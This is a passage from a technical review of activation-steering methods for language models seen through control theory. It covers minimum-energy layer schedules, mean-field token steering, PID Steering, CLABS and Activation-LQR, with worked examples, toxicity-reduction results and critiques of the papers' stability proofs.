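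Averaging over positive and negative pushes hides part of the nonlinearity. If a push of 0.1 raises the score by 0.15 and a push of −0.1 lowers it by 0.05, the measured gain is 0.2/0.2 = 1, the same as for a linear response of 0.1 in each direction. Averaging is sensible for estimating a slope, but a good match between slopes is weak evidence that the response is symmetric, and asymmetry matters because people usually steer in only one direction.

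### The minimum-energy schedule

Let h = (g₁, …, gₙ) be the list of gains and a = (a₁, …, aₙ) the list of pushes. In the linear approximation the score changes by h · a, the sum of gain times push over all layers. The task is to reach a change of Δy with the smallest energy, ‖a‖² = a₁² + … + aₙ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that h · a is at most ‖h‖‖a‖, so

‖a‖² ≥ Δy² / ‖h‖²

The two sides are equal only when a is a multiple of h. The multiple that produces Δy is

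a = Δy · h / ‖h‖²

A layer with twice the gain gets twice the push. Once the best layer has had a large push, a small push at a weaker layer raises the score more efficiently than pushing the best layer further.

Steering at a single layer with gain gₖ takes a push of Δy/gₖ and costs Δy²/gₖ². For the layer with the largest gain, h_max, the cost relative to the optimum is

‖h‖² / h_max²

This ratio is 1 if only one layer has any gain and n if all n layers have gains of equal size. In a 36-layer model, intervening at the best single layer can therefore use between 1 and 36 times as much energy as the optimal schedule.

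Suppose a four-layer network has gains of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 and a target of Δy = 2. These numbers are invented for illustration, not measured from GPT-2. The squared gains add up to 1.93, so the optimal schedule multiplies each gain by 2/1.93 ≈ 1.04.

| Schedule | Pushes at layers 1 to 4 | Energy | Sum of absolute sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum energy | 0.21, 0.52, 1.04, 0.83 | 2.07 | 2.59 |
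| Layers 3 and 4, in proportion to gain | 0, 0, 1.22, 0.98 | 2.44 | 2.20 |
| Uniform | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.56 | 3.20 |
| Best single layer | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Last layer | 0, 0, 0, 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.50 |

Steering only the best layer takes nearly twice as much energy as the optimum. Adding a second layer removes most of the difference. In general, when the m best layers are steered in proportion to their gains, the energy relative to the optimum is ‖h‖² divided by the sum of those layers' squared gains.

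On GPT-2-large, Nettasinghe and Joseph fixed the proportions of each schedule and searched for the smallest overall strength that raised the concept score by 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. The schedule from the surrogate used the least energy, or tied for the least, on every dataset and target. Uniform steering generally needed more, often two to five times as much. Steering only the last layer often took about ten times the optimal energy, and steering a single early or randomly chosen layer often took even more, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. These ratios exaggerate the differences in gain between layers, since a layer with a tenth of the gain needs a hundred times the energy.

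If the network were exactly linear and the gains exactly right, the optimal schedule would necessarily perform best, so the experiment tests the gains. Gains estimated on one set of prompts carried over to another, and pushing at many layers at once had roughly the combined effect predicted from the separate gains.

It doesn't show how much steering many layers saves over steering the best one. The main single-layer baselines were the last layer, a middle layer, an early layer and a random one, whereas Panickssery and colleagues, like Turner and colleagues, tried many layers and kept the best. The result for uniform steering doesn't show the saving either. Its cost relative to the optimum is n‖h‖²/(g₁ + … + gₙ)², which equals 1 plus the squared ratio of the gains' standard deviation to their mean, and very different gain curves can give the same value. If one of 36 layers has a gain of 1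 and the rest have 0.1, the cost is 2.4 times the optimum for uniform steering and 1.35 times for the best single layer. If 15 layers have a gain of 1 and the rest have 0, the cost is still 2.4 times the optimum for uniform steering but 15 times for the best single layer.

The best single layer is at least as good as the last, so where the last layer's cost is ten times the optimum, the best layer's is at most that. According to Nettasinghe and Joseph, some gain curves have a narrow peak and others a broad plateau, so the reduction in cost from spreading the intervention probably varies a good deal from task to task. When the peak is narrow, the reduction may be too small to justify steering at more than a few layers.

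Calculating the schedule for one score doesn't require the 32-dimensional surrogate. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the derivative of the score with respect to every layer's input in a single backward pass. Multiplying each derivative by the layer's steering vector gives the exact gain for small pushes. The surrogate is interesting mainly as evidence about how simple the network's response to steering is.

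Rough estimates of the gains are good enough. If a schedule's pushes are at an angle θ to the true gains, the sum of their squares is 1/cos²θ, or 1 + tan²θ, times the minimum needed for the same effect. If the estimated gains contain an error 30% as long as the vector of true gains and at right angles to it, that sum is only 9% above the minimum.

### When one layer is cheaper

As in the toy network, adding up absolute sizes instead of squares favours steering a single layer. In the last column of the table, the best single layer has the lowest total at 2.0, compared with 2.59 for the minimum-energy schedule and 3.2 for uniform steering. Steering only the last layer also gives a lower total than either of those schedules.

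This holds for any list of gains, because no layer can raise the score by more than h_max per unit of push. The absolute sizes must therefore add up to at least Δy/h_max, and using only the best layer achieves exactly that. The same contrast appears in the control of spacecraft and vehicles. *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) contrasts minimum-fuel control, which penalizes the absolute size of the input and tends to leave it at zero for much of the time, with minimum-energy control, which penalizes the square. Ballotta and colleagues describe penalizing absolute size as the usual tractable substitute for minimizing the number of nonzero inputs, which is generally very hard to do exactly.

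*Maximum Hands-Off Control* proposes penalizing a mixture of absolute and squared sizes. Applied to steering, this gives a schedule between those produced by either penalty alone. Layers whose gain is below a threshold get no push, and the others get a push proportional to how far their gain exceeds it. Putting more weight on absolute sizes raises the threshold until only the layer with the highest gain is pushed.

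A limit on the push at each layer changes the result again. Suppose that in the four-layer example the push at each layer can't exceed 1. The best layer alone then raises the score by at most 1.0, so steering more layers is necessary to reach the target of 2, rather than a way to reduce the total push. The smallest sum of absolute sizes comes from pushing the best layers to their limit first, with a push of 1 at layer 3, 1 at layer 4, and 0.4 at layer 2, for a total of 2.4.

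Energy can also exaggerate the benefit of spreading. In a 36-layer network whose layers pass every push through unchanged, one push of 1 at the first layer leads to the same final state as 36 pushes of 1/36 along the same direction, yet the second schedule uses 1/36 of the energy. The second schedule changes the activations more gradually, but if harm to the text depends mainly on how far the final state moves, both schedules do about the same harm. Absolute lengths are also misleading because, as Dhor and Chen note, residual-stream norms grow with depth, so a push of the same energy is relatively smaller at a late layer than at an early one.

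Reliability is a stronger reason to square the pushes. If the gain at each layer varies from prompt to prompt around its average, independently of the other layers and with the same standard deviation s, then the variance of the achieved shift is s² times the sum of the squared pushes, which is the energy. Under these assumptions, the effect of the minimum-energy schedule also varies least across prompts. With s = 0.2 in the four-layer example, the shift of 2 has a standard deviation of 0.29 under the optimal schedule and 0.4 when steering only the best layer.

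Suppose that on one prompt the gain of layer 3 drops from 1.0 to 0.2 and the other gains stay the same. A push of 2 at that layer then raises the score by only 0.4, while the minimum-energy schedule still raises it by 1.17 and uniform steering by 1.36. Nettasinghe and Joseph similarly explain that uniform steering performs well because it partially hedges against uncertainty. But real gains are unlikely to vary independently, because a push at layer 10 and a push at layer 11 pass through almost all the same later layers. If those layers respond weakly to a prompt, both pushes have less effect, so spreading them helps less.

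Nettasinghe and Joseph call their surrogate deliberately local and consider it essential to test the resulting schedule in the full model. They ran the energy comparison on GPT-2-large, the model the surrogate fits best. With under a billion parameters, it is small by current standards, though Skifstad and colleagues found some local linearity in larger models. The target shifts were small, and the outcome was a concept score calculated from the last token's activation. A schedule that moves this score with little energy may or may not make the text less toxic or more cheerful, and the energy figures don't measure whether the text remains fluent.

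### Steering a whole population of tokens

The GPT-2 schedule pushes one token while the others stay frozen. Haider, Eldesoukey and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-field Token Steering*, solve a minimum-energy problem for all tokens together, in a simplified mathematical transformer. Each token is a point on a sphere, since normalisation fixes the length of its vector, and depth is a continuous variable. As depth increases, a token at position x moves according to

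movement of x = pull of attention + u(x) + noise

Attention pulls each token toward an average of all the other tokens, weighted by how strongly it attends to each. Without control, tokens in such models tend to cluster. The controller adds the velocity u(x), which may differ at every depth and position. When the number of tokens is very large, we can describe them by a density over the sphere. In this mean-field limit, each token responds to the whole density rather than to particular neighbours.

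The problem is to turn a given starting density into a given final one with the least effort, where effort is the squared size of u averaged over tokens and summed over depth. Haider and colleagues show that the solution is a form of Schrödinger bridge, the most likely way for a cloud of randomly moving particles to get from one distribution to another. The best push is

u = σ ∇ log φ

where σ is the strength of the noise and φ is a positive function of position and depth. Tokens move towards higher values of φ, which mark positions that lead more easily to the target. In a standard bridge, one can find φ by solving linear equations. Here each token also influences the others through attention, which adds a term for the effect that moving one token has on the rest and makes the equations nonlinear.

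The researchers solve the equations by repeated approximation. They guess how the density changes with depth, solve one equation backwards from the last layer and another forwards from the first, and rescale both solutions to match the required densities at the two ends. They then update the guess and repeat until the guess stops changing. The method converged in their examples, but they have not proved that it always does.

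The examples are very small, and none involves a language model. In one, tokens on a circle start in a single cluster and end in two, holding 40% and 60% of the tokens. A second does the same on an ordinary sphere, with a split of 20% and 80%. In a third, tokens that would naturally form three clusters end up in two. The attention matrices are fixed and partly random. Haider and colleagues call their method a distributional analogue of activation steering, but nobody has shown which density of tokens would correspond to a polite answer, for example.

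Their controller acts at every depth, which is almost unavoidable when effort is squared and depth is continuous. Without attention or noise, a token that moves a distance of 1 over the full depth needs a speed of 1 and an effort of 1. Moving the same distance in a tenth of the depth takes a speed of 10 and an effort of 10² × 0.1 = 10. The effort grows without limit as the interval shrinks towards a single point. Similarly, in a network of n layers, intervening at a single layer can take n times the effort of spreading the intervention across all of them.

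Haider and colleagues leave open how well pushes at a few layers could approximate their controller. For one score and small pushes, the gain curve gives the exact penalty for leaving layers out. A population of interacting tokens has no such simple formula, because a push at one layer changes how strongly the tokens attract each other at every later layer.

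## Proportional, integral and derivative control across layers

The minimum-energy schedule is open-loop, so it applies the planned pushes even if the estimated gains are wrong. PID Steering, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, applies the best-known closed-loop controller, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, to the layers of a network.

### The three terms

Let eₖ be the error at step k, the setpoint minus the measured value. A PID controller applies the input

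uₖ = Kp · eₖ + Ki · (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₖ₋₁) + Kd · (eₖ − eₖ₋₁)

where Kp, Ki and Kd are the controller gains.

With only the proportional term, Kp · eₖ, the cruise control opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below the set speed. On a hill the car needs extra throttle to hold its speed, but the controller adds it only while the car is too slow, so the car settles a little below the set speed. Engineers call the remaining gap the steady-state error.

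The integral term adds up past errors. It keeps opening the throttle while the car is too slow and holds it steady when the error is zero. But by the time the car reaches the set speed, the sum is often too large, and it shrinks only when the error changes sign. The car therefore overshoots, going too fast for a while. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and eases off the throttle when the error is shrinking quickly.

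### Steering vectors as errors

In PID Steering, the setpoint at each layer is the mean activation over prompts that show the desired behaviour, and the measured value is the mean over prompts that don't. The error is the difference between them, which is the usual steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector, as Activation Addition does, is proportional control with that multiple as the gain Kp. Nguyen and colleagues also interpret Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT) and directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along the steering vector, as proportional control.

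The interpretation suits some of these methods better than others. In a feedback loop, steering at one layer must affect the error at later layers. Activation Addition computes its vectors from unsteered runs, so steering at layer 5 doesn't change the vector for layer 6. Directional ablation responds to the current activation, since it removes that activation's component along the chosen direction.

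Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) introduce Mean-AcT in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, which treats steering as moving one distribution of activations onto another. Their fuller method, Linear-AcT, rescales and shifts each entry of the activation, while Mean-AcT only shifts each entry by the difference in means. They estimate the shifts one layer at a time, which is called sequential estimation. After computing the first layer's shift, they run the model again with that shift in place, measure the difference that remains at the second layer, and repeat this through the last layer.

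Sequential estimation matters when steering several layers. Suppose ten layers pass every activation through unchanged, and the activations for the two sets of prompts differ by 1 at each layer. Steering vectors estimated from unsteered runs all have size 1, so adding all ten moves the activation by 10 instead of 1. With sequential estimation, the first vector closes the gap, so the other nine are zero.

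Nguyen and colleagues compared the two procedures on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. For Mean-AcT, sequential estimation lowered the share of toxic continuations from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma-2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama-3-8B. For Linear-AcT, the share fell from 1.87% to 1.68% on Llama but rose from 0.95% to 1.00% on Gemma.

### The error that proportional control leaves

Nguyen and colleagues pair prompts with and without the desired behaviour and follow the average error ēₖ from layer to layer:

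ēₖ₊₁ ≈ Āₖ(ēₖ − uₖ) + wₖ

Āₖ is the average Jacobian of layer k. The disturbance wₖ comes from differences between the pairs and from nonlinear effects. Suppose one pair has an error of 0 and a Jacobian of 1, and another has an error of 2 and a Jacobian of 2. The layer turns these errors into 0 and 4, which average 2. Multiplying the average error by the average Jacobian gives 1.5, so the differences between the pairs contribute 0.5 to the disturbance.

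Their proposition on steady-state error concerns the case in which Ā and w settle to constant values. Proportional control then leaves an error of

(I − (1 − Kp)Ā)⁻¹w

which is zero only if w is zero. In one dimension, with Ā = 1, w = 0.1 and Kp = 0.5, the rule is

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − 0.5eₖ + 0.1

From a starting error of 1, the next values are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and the error settles at 0.2. At that error the push is 0.1, which balances the disturbance. With an integral term, the accumulated error can supply that push even when the current error is zero.

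| Step | Proportional only | With Ki = 0.2 | With Ki = 0.05 | With Ki = 0.2 and Kd = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.23 | −0.40 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Largest overshoot | none | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

An integral gain of Ki = 0.2 removes the offset but causes a large overshoot. Adding a derivative term with Kd = 0.3 reduces the overshoot only from 0.40 to 0.37, and Kd = 0.7 would raise it to 0.41. Derivative terms are most useful in systems with momentum, which this one lacks. Lowering Ki to 0.05 reduces the overshoot far more.

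Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot if Kd is small enough. In their proof, they compare the controllers with and without the derivative term at the step before the peak, and assume that both have the same error and accumulated error. These values would already differ by then, so the proof is incomplete.

A simpler way to shrink the offset is to set Kp = 1. The controller then cancels the whole measured error at every layer, leaving only the newest disturbance, which is 0.1 in the example. Nguyen and colleagues show that this is also the fastest proportional setting. Mean-AcT at full strength already uses it, so an integral term can improve on Mean-AcT only by compensating in advance for the disturbance that each layer adds.

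### When the loop is stable

A badly tuned controller can make errors grow. Nguyen and colleagues analyze input-to-state stability, meaning that the effect of the initial error dies out and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. If M is the most that any average Jacobian can stretch a vector, proportional control is stable if Kp lies between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M. The range of Ki they give for Gemma-2-2B implies that M is about 7.4, so Kp would have to lie between about 0.86 and 1.14.

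For proportional-integral control, let q be a bound on how much (1 − Kp)Āₖ can stretch a vector. The stated conditions for stability are q < 1 and q + M · Ki < 1. Under these conditions, the integral term cancels the part of a constant disturbance that some push could have produced. If the disturbance or the Jacobian changes from layer to layer, some error remains. Another theorem shows that full PID control is also stable when Kd is small enough.

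The proof of the proportional-integral result contains a sign error. The proof bounds the errors by a simpler system. That system's characteristic polynomial should end in q − M · Ki, but the paper has q + M · Ki. With the correct sign, the simpler system is unstable for every positive Ki, so the bound does not establish the result.

The result is also false as stated. If every layer reverses the error, so that Ā = −1, with Kp = 0.5 and Ki = 0.1, the conditions hold, since 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, but the error eventually grows by about 6% per layer. In the one-dimensional case, with a constant, positive Ā, the condition is correct as long as Kp is at most 1 and Ki is positive. Real layers probably resemble this case more than the counterexample, because they add to the residual stream and seldom reverse it. PID Steering may be stable in practice, then, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

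### Whether a few dozen layers are enough

To test the theory, Nguyen and colleagues tracked the error through a randomly initialised Llama 3 model with 150 layers and through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a trained model with 36. At each layer they plotted the inner product of that layer's average error with the initial average error. Under proportional control the curve levelled off above zero. With an integral term it fell well below zero before returning close to it, and adding a derivative term made this dip much smaller.

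These curves have the predicted shapes, but the inner product measures the error only along its initial direction, so an error that has turned at right angles to that direction counts as zero even if it is still large. The error also has far more layers to settle in the random model than in the models used for the toxicity tests, which have 26 and 32.

A true steady state would require every layer to have the same Jacobian and disturbance, and real layers don't. Even if they did, the network could end before the error settles. In the table's example, the controller with Ki = 0.2 needs 15 steps before its error stays within 0.05, and from step 4 to step 7 its error is larger than under proportional control alone.

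Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a network has a finite number of layers and that nobody knows at which layer the error will settle. They recommend an integral gain that reduces the error quickly, with a derivative term to limit the overshoot. The case for the integral term doesn't depend entirely on reaching a steady state, because the term pushes harder and harder against an error that keeps the same sign over many layers. Tests are needed to show whether this improves the generated text.

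### Toxicity and image style

The toxicity tests used 1,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and a classifier that labels each continuation as toxic or not. Nguyen and colleagues averaged ten runs. Rodríguez and colleagues had earlier tested Mean-AcT in nearly the same way, and Skifstad and colleagues later tested both methods themselves.

| Tests by | Model | Toxic without steering | With Mean-AcT | With PID Steering |
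| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | not tested |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | not tested |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.50% | 0.86% |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.72% | 0.70% |
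| Skifstad and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.64% | 3.52% |

In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests, PID Steering reduced toxicity about eightfold on both Gemma and Llama. Its advantage over sequential Mean-AcT was less than 0.2 percentage points on Gemma, where each method had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and about half a percentage point on Llama. When a language model replaced the classifier as the judge of toxicity, PID Steering again produced fewer toxic texts, with 2.90% against 3.23% on Gemma and 4.36% against 5.09% on Llama.

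The damage to other abilities was small. On Llama, PID Steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences from 9.06 to 9.56, while sequential Mean-AcT raised it to 9.83. On Gemma, PID Steering raised it from 13.98 to 15.22, slightly more than sequential Mean-AcT, which raised it to 14.92.

Skifstad and colleagues did not reproduce this advantage. In their tests, PID Steering did worse than Mean-AcT on Gemma and about equally well on Llama, and neither method reduced toxicity on Qwen. They were comparing both methods with their own, and may not have found the best settings for either. Still, an improvement that depends so much on who runs the test is weak evidence that the integral and derivative terms help.

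The strongest evidence for the integral term comes from tests on Gemma-2-2B in which Nguyen and colleagues varied the controller gains. Toxicity fell sharply as Ki rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. A small derivative term kept results from getting worse at high Ki, especially with Kp = 0. A Kp of 0 is far outside the range of 0.86 to 1.14, so the stability conditions are a poor guide to which settings work.

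Nguyen and colleagues also steered the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles. They computed the vectors from 2,048 captions, with and without words describing the style, and tested them on 512 others. They varied the steering strength from 0 to 1. Between 0.4 and 0.8, PID Steering produced a more recognisable style than Mean-AcT, but the images matched the original captions slightly less well. This may be only because the integral term made the intervention stronger. Comparing the two methods at equal intervention energy could settle this, both for images and for toxicity.

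### A loop closed in advance

Nguyen and colleagues describe PID Steering as closed-loop. Skifstad and colleagues object that it is effectively open-loop because the control signals are computed offline. The method does measure and respond to errors while estimating the vectors, but those errors are averages over the training prompts, and every new prompt then receives the same vectors.

It is as if engineers recorded the cruise control's throttle settings while driving a typical car over a hill, then replayed them in all other cars. Heavier cars would go too slowly and lighter ones too fast.

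The recording still has advantages over a plan made without feedback. It accounts for how earlier pushes change later layers and corrects for the average disturbance. Replaying it requires no measurements during generation, and fixed additions can't start the oscillations that live feedback can. The stability theorems therefore concern the estimation procedure more than the steered model.

PID Steering can't correct for variation between prompts. If one prompt needs a push of 1 and another needs 3, a shared push of 2 makes the average error zero, but it overshoots on the first prompt and falls short on the second. The method may therefore improve the average effect without making steering more reliable. Skifstad and colleagues also tested a PID controller that measures the current activation in each run.

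### Proportional-integral control across tokens

*Right Token, Right Time* uses live feedback from one token to the next. It steers at a single layer, the 16th, with a fixed vector and strength, and its controller only selects which tokens to steer. Every method in the comparison may steer the same average share of tokens, so none can gain an advantage by steering more often.

The controller, called CLABS, measures how far the current activation already lies along the desired direction, in standard deviations from its usual value. Call this measurement sₜ for token t, and let the error eₜ be the setpoint minus sₜ. The controller also keeps a running average of recent errors, ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ, and steers the token with probability

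pₜ = p₀ + κp · eₜ + κi · ēₜ

limited to values between 0 and 1. The researchers adjust p₀ until the controller uses its budget. With β = 0.2, the average covers roughly the last five tokens. A persistent shortfall therefore raises the probability more than a single badly aligned token does.

Their stability analysis assumes a linear response:

sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + (1 − φ)b + g · mₜ + noise

where mₜ is 1 if the controller steers token t and 0 if it doesn't. The number φ, between 0 and 1, says how much of the alignment carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering, and g is the effect of steering one token. With a = φ − gκp, the loop is stable if

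0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκi < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

The proof is sound for this linear model, as long as the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. The experiments used κp = 1 and κi = β = 0.2. The right-hand limit is then at least 9, which allows g to be as large as 45 standard deviations. The condition on a is much stricter, because it requires g to be no larger than φ, which is less than 1. At these settings, the proportional term is much more likely than the integral term to violate the conditions.

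The running average gradually discounts old errors, so it can sustain a constant push only if a constant error remains. It therefore reduces the offset without removing it. For example, with φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, b = 0, p₀ = 0.1 and a setpoint of 0.75, the remaining error is 0.143 without the integral term and 0.125 with it. In the experiments, the researchers readjusted p₀ whenever they changed the controller gains. They point out that this also shifts the offset, so the formula doesn't predict which controller will do best on a fixed budget.

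CLABS was tested on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness. On the smallest budgets, it changed behaviour two to three times as much as steering randomly chosen tokens. For the two emotions, steering about half the tokens achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

Another experiment on Gemma tested the controller's two terms separately and together, with half the tokens steered. Random steering reduced the toxicity score by 0.12, the integral term alone by 0.15, the proportional term alone by 0.21, and both together by 0.24. Perplexity was 8.4 without steering, 8.6 with the full controller, and 9.8 with random steering. The toxicity reductions had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 over only three random seeds. Feedback clearly helped, mostly through the proportional term, but the extra 0.03 from adding the integral term is less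 certain.

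## Feedback computed from the network's own Jacobians

A PID controller calculates its push from present and past errors, without a model of the layers still to come. It therefore corrects an error that the next layer would erase anyway, and pushes no harder against one that the next layer would double. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from the 1960s, does use such a model. Skifstad and colleagues (ICML 2026) build this model of the layers from the Jacobians of the language model they steer.

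### The linear quadratic regulator

Let dₖ be the deviation at layer k, meaning the state minus the target state. A positive deviation therefore needs a negative push. If the controller adds its push uₖ after layer k, then

dₖ₊₁ = Aₖdₖ + uₖ

LQR finds the pushes that minimise

cost = sum over layers of (dₖᵀQdₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ) + dₙ₊₁ᵀQ_f dₙ₊₁

When the state is a single number, each term is a squared deviation or push times a penalty. Q penalizes deviations along the way, Q_f penalizes the final deviation, and R penalizes pushes. A larger R makes the controller push less and leaves a larger error.

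The solution works backwards from the last layer. Let Sₖ be the matrix for which dᵀSₖd is the lowest possible cost of starting at layer k with deviation d. After the last layer nothing remains to be done, so Sₙ₊₁ = Q_f. For each earlier layer,

Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + R)⁻¹Sₖ₊₁Aₖ

Sₖ = Q + AₖᵀSₖ₊₁(Aₖ − Kₖ)

This is the Riccati recursion, and the best push is uₖ = −Kₖdₖ. The matrix Kₖ first applies Aₖ to predict the deviation after layer k, then scales each part of the result according to its future penalty. If the future penalty on a part has weight s and the penalty on pushing has weight r, the controller removes the fraction s/(s + r) of that part. It therefore removes almost all of a deviation that later layers would amplify and leaves alone one that they would erase.

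In a simple example, two layers pass a single number through unchanged, and the starting error is 1. The final error and each push have penalty weights of 1, and the error between the layers has no penalty. At the second layer, K₂ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and S₂ = 1/2. At the first, K₁ = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. The controller first pushes by −1/3, which reduces the error to 2/3. It then pushes by −1/3 again, half the remaining error, which reduces the error to 1/3. The total penalty is 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/3. If the controller can push only once, its best push is −1/2, which leaves an error of 1/2 and a total penalty of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

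The plan changes when the second layer does something to the error:

| Second layer multiplies the error by | First push | Second push | Error left | Cost | Cost with the best single push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The starting error is 1 in every row, so a proportional controller would make the same first push each time. LQR's first push ranges from zero to two thirds of the error. When errors along the way aren't penalized, LQR's pushes are proportional to the gains, as in the minimum-energy schedule for GPT-2. Unlike that schedule, LQR stops short of the target when further pushing would increase the effort penalty by more than it would reduce the error penalty.

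With n layers that change nothing, the cost falls to 1/(n + 1), while the cost of a single push stays at 1/2. This advantage comes from squaring the pushes, as with intervention energy. The two pushes of −1/3 leave the same error as one push of −2/3 would.

### From a regulator to a steering method

Activation-LQR, the method of Skifstad and colleagues, needs a target at every layer. They take the difference in means between two sets of prompts, call its length μₖ, and scale it to a vector vₖ of length 1. The setpoint is

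β*ₖ = λμₖ

where λ is a strength that the user chooses once for all layers. Multiplying by μₖ adapts the setpoint to each layer, since activations are larger in some layers than in others. The measured value is vₖᵀxₖ, which says how far the current state lies along vₖ. The controller adds

uₖ = (β*ₖ − vₖᵀxₖ)Kₖvₖ

If μₖ is 4 and λ is 1.5, the setpoint is 6. The controller pushes a state with a measured value of 5 by Kₖvₖ, and a state at 2 by four times as much. It pushes a state at 7 in the opposite direction, so in a toxicity test it would make an unusually harmless state slightly more toxic.

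The rule for the setpoint works best if states without the concept have measured values near zero. Suppose toxic prompts average 10 along vₖ and harmless ones average 14. The difference is 4, so λ = 1 gives a setpoint of 4, which is further in the toxic direction than the toxic prompts' average. This doesn't seem to have caused trouble in practice, since raising λ lowered toxicity on nearly every model and setting tested.

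Computing Jacobians for every new prompt would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, at the average state of the prompts that show the desired behaviour. They then run the Riccati recursion and reuse the resulting controller gains for all prompts and tokens. The method is still closed-loop because the measured value comes from the current run.

This law uses only one direction per layer, although the state equation allows any vector. The product Kₖvₖ is fixed because Kₖ and vₖ are, so the measurement affects only how much of it is added. Activation-LQR is therefore ordinary steering along a redirected vector, with a strength that adapts to the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the matrices Kₖ take up 2 GB of memory, but for a single concept one could store just the products Kₖvₖ, in about half a megabyte. The full matrices are useful for switching between concepts.

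Activation-LQR also assumes that a state on target at one layer will be on target at the next without steering. This doesn't hold for the setpoints λμₖ, since the network itself may raise or lower the concept between layers. If the measured value is 2 below the setpoint at layer 5 and the network would close this gap by layer 6 on its own, Activation-LQR pushes anyway and then has to correct the overshoot. An LQR controller can account for this drift by adding a constant term to its plan, but Activation-LQR doesn't.

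It also lacks an integral term, so it can leave a steady-state error, as proportional control does.

### How similar a layer's Jacobians are

Reusing the controller gains is safe only if a layer responds to pushes in much the same way on every prompt. In the two-layer example, if the controller is designed for a second layer that passes errors through unchanged, but on one prompt that layer doubles them, the pushes are still −1/3 and −1/3, and the final error is 1 instead of 1/3. Feedback at a third layer could correct some of this error, but any error left after the last layer can't be corrected.

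To test this, Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians from different prompts at the same layer. One can split any matrix into input directions, the output directions it maps them to, and the factors by which it stretches them, called singular values. In the Jacobians they sampled, a few singular values were much larger than the rest. Their similarity score compares the output directions for these largest values, giving more weight to directions with larger singular values.

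For related prompts, the scores for Gemma-2-2B were about 0.8 in early and late layers and around 0.5 in the middle, clearly above those of random matrices, which served as a baseline for chance agreement. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama models. Similarity was lower between code and Japanese text than within a single set of prompts, such as code, but it did not disappear.

A layer with exactly the same Jacobian everywhere would be linear, apart from a constant. A score of 0.8 is evidence that early and late layers come fairly close to this, but the score leaves out the input directions. For example, one matrix might turn (1, 0) into (1, 0) and erase (0, 1), while another turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and erases (1, 0). Both produce output only along (1, 0), so they get a perfect score of 1, even though a push along (1, 0) passes through the first unchanged and disappears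 in the second. For steering, a better test would compare what the Jacobians do to the steering vector.

### What the tracking bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the steered state can stray from a reference trajectory, here the average states of the desired prompts. Let Φₖ,ᵢ be the product of the closed-loop matrices A − K from layer i up to layer k − 1. Then

‖dₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖‖d₁‖ + sum over i < k of ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖(‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖dᵢ‖²)

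The first term is what remains of the initial deviation. The sum adds two errors from each layer. One, εᵢ, arises because putting an average state through a layer doesn't give the average of the outputs, so the average states don't form a real trajectory. The other is the linearisation error. The theorem assumes that each layer is smooth and that Lᵢ bounds its curvature near the reference.

The bound's usefulness depends on the closed-loop matrices. If they halve every deviation and each layer adds an error of at most 0.1, the total error settles at 0.2 or below. If they increase deviations by 10% per layer, an initial deviation can grow twelvefold over the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

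In ten test runs on that model, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. This is weaker evidence for the bound than it seems, because the researchers set each Lᵢ to the largest value observed in runs of the same kind. With Japanese or adversarial prompts, the bound became looser, but the actual deviations stayed stable.

The theorem also assumes a different controller from the one used for steering. Its controller, like the one in the ten test runs, uses feedback on deviations in every direction. Activation-LQR corrects only the component along vₖ, so its closed-loop matrix is Aₖ − Kₖvₖvₖᵀ, and perpendicular deviations go uncorrected. In the toy network with steering vector (1, 0), a deviation of (0, 1) counts as zero error. Layer 3 then turns it into (0.4, 1), which has an error of 0.4 that the controller could not have prevented.

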